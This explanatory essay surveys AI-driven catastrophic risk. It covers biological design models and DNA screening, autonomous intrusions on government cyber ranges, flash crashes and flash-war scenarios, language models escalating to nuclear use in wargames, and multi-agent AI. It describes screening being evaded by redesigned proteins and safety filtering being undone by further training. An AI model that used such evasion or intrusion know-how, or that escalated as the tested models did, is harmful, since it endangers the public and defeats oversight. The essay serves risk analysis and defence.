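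The most capable AI models for biology have improved quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the recent work. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from all domains of life. Researchers used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of these worked in laboratory tests. A protein model called ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attach to chosen targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those designed by earlier methods. These abilities are useful for making medicines and vaccines.

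Making a working bacteriophage is still far from causing a human pandemic. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They treat predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein, writing a genome and building a living organism as separate achievements, and making an organism dangerous as a further one. Later work found that Evo 2 produced viable bacteriophage genomes only within a narrow range around known ones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI has greatly improved design, but much less is known about its effect on the later steps.

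In chemistry, researchers took a drug-discovery model that penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents and others new. These were only designs, and somebody would still have to make the substance. Chemicals, unlike viruses, don't multiply after release, so an attacker needs roughly a thousand times as much to harm a thousand times as many people. Better design software therefore seems much less likely to lead to a worldwide catastrophe through a chemical attack than through a biological one.

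Few specialised biological models have any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey that found any safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which uses a different sample, reports safeguards on 1.4% of notable biological models other than language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

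The safety report also cites a finding that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Chan and colleagues give the same 61.5% from a detailed analysis of 57 leading tools. If both refer to the same analysis, as seems likely, the 61.5% represents eight of only about thirteen tools, so it is less precise than it sounds. A government could consider eight tools individually, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

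Developers of genome models can't copy the safeguards of chat models. A chat model can learn to refuse dangerous requests because a request in ordinary language often reveals what the user wants. A genome model receives a stretch of DNA and continues it, and the DNA looks the same whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The main alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers trained the model further on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to predict one worrying property of virus variants.

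AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 about protein models with open weights, trained parameters that anyone can download and alter. Filtering the training data worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could sometimes undo it. Filtering may still stop people who lack the skill or data for further training.

### Screening orders for DNA

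A pathogen designed on a computer has to be physically made before it can infect anyone. Most researchers buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order, and many of those companies check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. This screening works whether or not the customer used AI to design the sequence.

This comparison can miss dangerous proteins because it looks for similarity to known hazards, and design models can produce proteins with the same function but a quite different sequence. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which Wittmann and colleagues used protein-design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern, which existing screening failed to detect reliably. Wittmann and colleagues disclosed the flaw responsibly, and revised screening detected substantially more of the altered versions. In a later evaluation of four screening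 systems, they found that some updated tools could detect the proteins, but warned that progress in protein design would soon require better tools.

The longer-term fix is to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and models that predict biological function could help with this. Chan and colleagues also want suppliers to verify customers and share information about suspicious orders. Desktop machines that make DNA pose a separate problem because an outside supplier may never see the order, so Chan and colleagues recommend building tamper-resistant screening into the machines.

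In the invented example, suppose that every attacker has to order material and that screening stops nine out of ten dangerous orders. The chance of production falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Even if AI raises the chance of a workable design to 0.25, the expected number of disasters is 0.025 a year, half the number expected with neither AI nor screening. The benefit would be smaller if some attackers could obtain the material another way. But the example shows why a government might get more from improving screening than from trying to restrict every model that could contribute to a design.

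### Chat models and laboratory skill

For several years, the evidence on chat models came mostly from written tests and small exercises. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. The largest public experiment since then tested people in a real laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. The rest had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with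 language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The language models seemed to help a little with intermediate steps. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

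In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that factor applied to the production stage of the invented chain, the expected number of disasters would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07 a year. At the ends of the interval, it would be about 0.04 or 0.13. The experiment is therefore compatible with language models slightly reducing the novices' chances of success, having no effect, or more than doubling them.

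So few people finished that the experiment would probably have missed a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. It also left out some of the difficulties an attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Most importantly, the experiment used models from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for leading models.

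Other studies have found larger effects on planning than on practical work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also reported that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This alone doesn't show how much the model helped, since more than half of the people without one in Hong's experiment succeeded at growing cells.

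These results are consistent with each other if AI helps much more with planning than with the practical skill of carrying out a plan. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues mention, the barrier posed by practical skill is overstated, and experiments like Hong's understate the risk. Automation could also make this barrier less relevant. In three laboratory tests, scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. This is far from a fully automated laboratory, but a person who can send instructions to a reliable robot needs less pipetting skill.

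How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. A lone attacker gains information but still lacks equipment and practice. An organised group can divide the work, and a laboratory employee already has access and can bypass many checks. AI might improve a state programme only slightly, but because such a programme has experts, private data and advanced equipment, that could matter more than a large improvement in a novice's chances.

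The division between floor and ceiling is also becoming less clear. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, language models that write and run software, could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a general-purpose assistant could choose a biological tool for a user and translate its inputs and outputs. A novice with such an assistant might be able to make some use of software that only specialists could operate before. Safeguards on the assistant would then also partly limit misuse of the biological model, but only as long as the user had no equally capable assistant without safeguards.

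### Attacks on computer networks

AI can get much further through the steps of a computer attack than through those of a biological attack, because the computer attacker's work is digital. AISI measures how far models get using cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. But nobody was defending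 either network, and the model began with access to each.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

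Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important network protection. Automated security software was running, but no team was watching for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect, although the models still had no passwords. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. In some respects the result was a low estimate, since a larger budget or a human expert could have improved the models' performance.

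Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

The low cost matters as much as the success rate. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, which a criminal group could afford. If only 1% succeeded against real targets, the group would break into ten networks. In terms of the formula, AI may raise the number of attempts more than the chance that each one works.

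Doing lasting damage to power, water or finance takes more than breaking into a network. The computers in a power company's offices may be separate from those that control its equipment, and control systems vary from site to site. An attacker who reached the control systems would also have to do harm that engineers couldn't reverse by restarting machines, replacing parts or operating equipment by hand. To cause a blackout lasting months, the attacker would have to succeed at many sites before operators disconnected those sites from the network. Banks can restore records from backups and cancel false transactions, though a long interruption could leave people unable to buy food.

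Real incidents so far have been much smaller. IOActive's *Cybersecurity Research & Resources* describes an incident that took a small British gas generator offline for four days in July 2026. The government confirmed it but hasn't formally attributed it, so it isn't evidence of what AI can do. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after what it describes as an AI-powered hack. An outage of days is serious for someone waiting for a benefit payment, but no cyber range result shows that AI could cause a nationwide outage lasting months.

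### Defence against offence

The same skills help defenders. British officials used leading AI models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

Eight days is a great improvement, but it is still about twelve times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because a run on the range isn't an attack on a newly discovered flaw, but the difference helps to explain why the NCSC now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours. The NCSC also advises them to disconnect old systems that nobody can update, because AI that finds flaws is of limited use to a defender who can't repair them.

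Defenders have some lasting advantages in computing. A software company can search its own code before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Defenders can also get the best models first. AISI found that open-weight models, which attackers can run without supervision, had recently narrowed their lag behind the leading closed models, and its summary of that work puts the lag at four to seven months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. The delay helps only if organisations use it to make repairs, and a small water company may have nobody to do them.

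Biological defence is slower because a vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December. Better design software could have saved only a few days, so AI that helps only with design faces the same limit in defence as in attack.

AI can still help defenders before an outbreak begins. Chan and colleagues recommend AI-supported monitoring for new pathogens, automated checks on who uses biological tools, and early access to leading models for qualified defenders. Older measures such as masks and clean indoor air are especially useful against a newly designed pathogen because they work even if nobody knows its sequence. However, governments have to pay for them in years without an epidemic.

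On this evidence, AI could eventually give well-run defenders of computers an advantage over attackers, but there would be a dangerous period while they catch up. The balance in biology looks worse, because defenders may need to protect billions of people from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Biological weapons remain difficult to produce, however, and that difficulty currently provides much of the protection against them.

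### Whether this harm could become existential

A successful biological attack could cause a global catastrophe. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which arose naturally, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, far above Chin's threshold for a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a stricter threshold, under which a catastrophe affects about a tenth of the world's population.

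Making humanity extinct is much harder. If a pathogen killed 99% of people, about 80 million would survive. Some communities would already be isolated, others would isolate themselves, and some people would probably resist the disease. Survivors might still fail to rebuild, particularly if crops and power stations needed specialists who had died. Grey and Segerie cite an assessment that such a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

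The molecules of living things have a consistent left- or right-handed form, and mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that a mirror organism could evade immune systems and spread through ecosystems, which would remove some of the protections that make ordinary epidemics survivable. Nobody has built a self-replicating mirror organism, but researchers estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. In December 2024 scientists called for a moratorium on research aimed at creating them. AI might speed up such work, but current models make poor predictions about mirror molecules because they have little data to learn from.

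Repeated attacks are another possible route. One disaster every twenty years leaves time to recover, but several a year might not, even if each were survivable alone. This route would require AI to remove most of the obstacles to an attack, including those in production, while defences barely improved. Computer attacks seem less likely to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves, because people and most equipment would survive. They could more plausibly raise the risk indirectly, for example by deepening a crisis between nuclear powers.

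The evidence for risk without AGI differs by field. A genome model that can't hold a conversation isn't AGI by any common definition, so the danger from biological design models supports all three versions of the claim, including never-AGI. The results on Zero Energy came from general-purpose models. If Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra belongs to the AGI era, a catastrophe it caused would not be an example of risk without AGI. A specialised program with the same skill would be just as dangerous, but AISI didn't test one.

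### Whether the law reaches small models

Laws written for large general-purpose models mostly do not cover small specialised ones. The European Union's AI Act requires a general-purpose model to be capable of a wide range of distinct tasks. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

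Evo 2 falls below both thresholds. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and was trained on nine trillion base pairs. Multiplying the parameters by the units of training data and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. The model is also too specialised to fit either definition comfortably. Many protein models are far smaller.

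The United States briefly had a rule that would have covered Evo 2. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the order's general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to danger in biology, where a small model trained on the right data could be more useful to an attacker than a large one trained on harmless bacteria.

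Governments could define the models by what they do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) quotes a definition from the American AI Safety Institute that covers any model able to help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. This definition would include small models, but also thousands of harmless ones and probably most chat models, so a law that used it would also need criteria for which models are dangerous. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British regulation, describes proposals to identify the riskiest biological tools, require risk assessments and restrict access to qualified researchers. It also suggests that governments might do better to start with assessments based on published research and with voluntary guidelines.

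*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter) offers developers a way to limit access without waiting for legislation. Managed access works only while the developer controls the model. Coding agents may weaken it further, because a user whose agent could rebuild a biological tool from the published papers would not need the developer's permission. AISI has tested whether agents can do this.

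Size thresholds cause a similar problem in the protection of infrastructure. IOActive points out that Britain's network security regulations cover electricity generators only if their combined capacity is at least two gigawatts, so the small gas generator that went offline in July fell outside them. The government and the energy regulator have since confirmed plans to set basic requirements for all licensed energy companies. Rules for the later stages of the biological chain can avoid the problem in the same way. A legal duty to screen DNA orders would apply whether an order was designed with a chat model, a small protein model or no AI.

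## Automated markets and weapons that react faster than people

Engineered viruses and computer attacks need an attacker, but automated systems that react quickly to one another can do great damage even when nobody means harm and nothing breaks.

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on the biology of flies. The biologist Michael Eisen traced the prices to software that reset both of them about once a day. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have had to buy one. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so they doubled roughly every three days, and the higher one passed $23 million before somebody stepped in.

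Such a loop escalates if each reply is larger than the move it answers, and dies out if each is smaller. If two systems each answer the other's last move with one 1.2 times as large, the twentieth reply is about 38 times the original move. If each reply is 0.8 times as large, the twentieth is about 1% of the original. Speed doesn't change whether the loop escalates, but it affects whether a person can intervene in time. A price that starts at $50 and grows by 27% a round passes $23 million after about 55 rounds, which gives people almost eight weeks to notice if each round takes a day, but less than a minute if each takes a second.

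### Tight coupling and reliable organisations

Critch and Krueger cite the theory of normal accidents, which comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Trouble spreads through a tightly coupled system before anyone can intervene because there is no slack between its parts. The process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, and nobody can substitute other equipment at short notice. In a chemical plant, for example, a reaction continues while the operators discuss it. A university is loosely coupled because a lecture can be postponed for a week if the lecturer falls ill.

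Perrow's other condition is complexity, where parts affect one another in ways their designers didn't plan and their operators can't see. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. They may be rare, but they follow from the design, and careful staff can't eliminate them. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding connections. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch adds that tight coupling tends to spread, because engineers often patch its problems with more tight links.

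Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin, Todd LaPorte and other social scientists studied organisations that seem to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents, and researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Their staff train constantly, check one another's work and report small errors early. Anyone who sees a danger can act on it, so a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that people who deploy AI should learn from these organisations, and Critch agrees.

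But nobody can practise nuclear war every day, the way a carrier's crew practises its dangerous task. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that Perrow's fitted better. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Somebody had time to stop them by driving onto the runway, because aircraft need minutes to get into the air. If a system reacts in milliseconds, its designers have to build in a way to stop it beforehand.

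### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The American stock market had a way to do this in May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worry about Greece's debts had already pushed prices down, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. It had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took twenty minutes, while the company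 had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

The fund's program linked its sales to trading volume, which is usually sensible because a busy market can absorb more. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and never hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived.

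The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed down stock prices too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

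At 2:45:28 a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price, as it does at the beginning of each trading day. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

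Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but together they left some shares without buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders at prices nobody expected to trade at. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

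Most of the programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. The sixteen accounts they classed as high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) likewise found no single culprit.

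Misuse may also have played a part. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 with fraud and market manipulation, partly over thousands of E-mini orders he placed just before the crash. If the charges were right, dishonest orders had weakened the market beforehand, but the loop between the fund's program and the fast traders did not require anyone to act dishonestly.

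### Why exchanges can pause a market

A circuit breaker is a rule that suspends trading when a price moves too far too fast. Within months of the crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes whenever their price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. A pause interrupts the loop long enough for people to check their data and for buyers to return. Pauses don't always work. On 24 August 2015, with new rules in force, many exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) again sold at prices far from the value of their contents.

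Stop Logic worked partly because every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, so a single rule stopped everyone at the same moment and nobody lost by stopping first. Firms that paused separately made the fall in individual shares worse. An exchange can also cancel trades, because they are only entries in a record, and low prices attract buyers once the panic is over.

No authority can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt trading. A government that halts its own forces can't be sure that the enemy will halt too. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch or undo its explosion.

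### Flash war

Critch imagines two countries that each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond automatically to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, each country appoints people to watch the system's output, under public orders to retaliate in the same way if it reports an attack. A system malfunctions and falsely reports one, and the people watching it start a war that kills everyone.

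The watchers don't help because they have no information that the machine lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Only about 9% of alarms would then be real. Watchers who knew this would have good reason to wait. But if their orders are to act on the alarm and they always obey, the result is the same as if the sensor launched the missiles automatically.

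An independent second sensor would help them. If it were equally accurate and also reported an attack, the probability of a real attack would rise from 9% to about 99.9%. If it reported nothing, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. If both sensors relied on the same faulty data, the second would add nothing. Human operators therefore reduce the risk only if they have other evidence, have time to consider it and are willing to doubt the warning, as a Soviet officer was during a false alarm in 1983.

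Deterrence, the attempt to prevent a terrible attack by threatening a terrible reply, causes the war in both versions. Critch treats this as a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to produce the same result no matter who carries out its steps. He accepts that better sensors would make the war less likely. But as long as both sides have promised annihilation, any error that looks like an attack can start the war.

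Deterrence can also encourage governments to automate their weapons. A country that might lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them before the enemy's arrive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control.

However, deterrence doesn't have to be fast. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether bombs have fallen and still retaliate, so a false alarm would not start a war. The danger in Critch's story comes less from deterrence than from a promise to retaliate before anyone has confirmed the attack, and a government could drop that promise without giving up its weapons. Critch also stipulates that the war kills everyone. A large nuclear war would certainly be a global catastrophe, but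 human extinction is much less certain.

Neither version requires AGI, because a radar, a threshold and a launch rule would be enough. The mechanism therefore supports all three claims (never-AGI, before-AGI and bystander-AGI).

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower scenario that begins with small clashes. Robots make countries self-sufficient, so countries trade less and have less to lose from a war. Armies guard their borders with fleets of tens of millions of drones, which only software can coordinate. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by writing red lines into that software. When one side crosses a red line, the other side's fleet attacks at once and goes too far, crossing a more serious one. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it difficult in practice and fear looking weak. The fighting spreads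 until almost everyone is dead.

In this story, the fleets answer attacks with greater force, so the conflict escalates as the booksellers' prices did. If they always answered with less force, a clash would die out, though an enemy might exploit that restraint. Critch observes that slow wars give people more chances to make peace. The story also assumes that industries can build millions of drones with little human labour, which may require AI close to AGI, so it is weaker evidence for risk without AGI than the flash war is.

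### Language models in simulated crises

The software in these examples follows rigid rules. A language model could in principle weigh the circumstances as a cautious adviser would. Researchers have tested how models behave in fictional crises.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some developed arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies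 several times.

Payne's tournament is closer to a real crisis because it lasts many turns. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

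Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action. Only the affected model knew that this was a mistake. According to Payne's main account, both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents escalated only a little further. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

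Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2%. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

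The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, far below Payne's 64% to 86%. His measure may overstate use, because a model could pass the tactical threshold by threatening a strategic attack, which his scale ranks above a tactical strike. His games also let models remember betrayals, always ended with a winner, and had deadlines in some scenarios.

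There are strong reasons not to treat either set of figures as a forecast of real decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private messages to the enemy or a request for more information. Payne's tournament also had no human players. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

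The experiments are better evidence that the models are unreliable than that they are aggressive. A model whose advice changes with the language or the deadline, or when the question is repeated, could mislead a government even if its average answer were moderate.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. If kept, these commitments rule out the version of the flash war in which machines retaliate by themselves.

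Commitments to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch decisions don't prevent that person from acting on a machine's mistake. A language model with no connection to the launch system could still summarise the intelligence a president reads or draw up the list of options. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. They want researchers to test complete systems, with their actual instructions and documents, because a model may behave differently once an organisation has adapted it. A stronger commitment would also cover warnings of an attack, for example by requiring confirmation from a source that doesn't depend on the same software.

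### How much a market crash can show about war

The flash crash is direct evidence that fast programs with sensible rules can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. The mechanism isn't specific to markets, so it should also apply to weapons, but only if they respond to one another automatically and with little delay. We can't tell from market data whether any country's weapons do this.

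The crash also cannot show how likely a flash war is. Trading firms connect their computers to one market because they profit from constant trading, while opposing armies mostly watch each other and have strong reasons not to fire. A falling price reaches every trader at once, whereas two governments watch each other through separate sensors and their leaders can telephone each other.

False alarms in real nuclear forces, like those Sagan studied, are more relevant evidence. None has led to nuclear war, but that doesn't show that the risk was low. A record of 20 serious, independent false alarms without a war would still be statistically compatible with a chance of war as high as 14% for each. People also had at least a few minutes to question most of the real alarms, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen with systems that respond in seconds.

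## Groups of AI systems with joint powers and shared faults

The booksellers' pricing programs, like the trading programs in the flash crash, did damage by reacting to one another. Groups of AI systems can be dangerous in two other ways. They may combine their abilities to do something none of them could do alone, and systems that look separate may all fail at once because they share a flaw.

### Abilities that no single system has

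Critch and Krueger give a simple example of joint capability, in which one group's system becomes prepotent by using an algorithm that another group published. They call this uncoordinated development because no single team built the dangerous system. Members of both groups might even suspect what the combination could do and still have good local reasons to continue, much as countries do when they burn fossil fuels. The world could then build up what Critch and Krueger call "AI pollution".

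A proposed remedy is for someone to assess what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination. A thousand published components make about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three, which is too many to assess one by one, so an assessor would have to guess which combinations matter.

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, from 2019, describes a much larger group. He argued that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from coordinating many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one agent that did everything. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Some services would develop new ones, so the range of tasks they covered could keep growing without any one system becoming general. The model is partly reassuring, since a translation service that stops when the document is finished would gain little from acquiring power.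 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts the model among the proposals for building safer AI.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to today's AI agents. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A coordinating agent asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

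Tomašev and colleagues expect firms to favour such groups because routine tasks rarely require the most expensive model. For now, the cost of connecting agents keeps networks sparse. Common communication standards lower that cost, and if it fell close to zero, networks could grow faster than their safeguards. A better coordinating program could also suddenly turn a loose network into a capable group.

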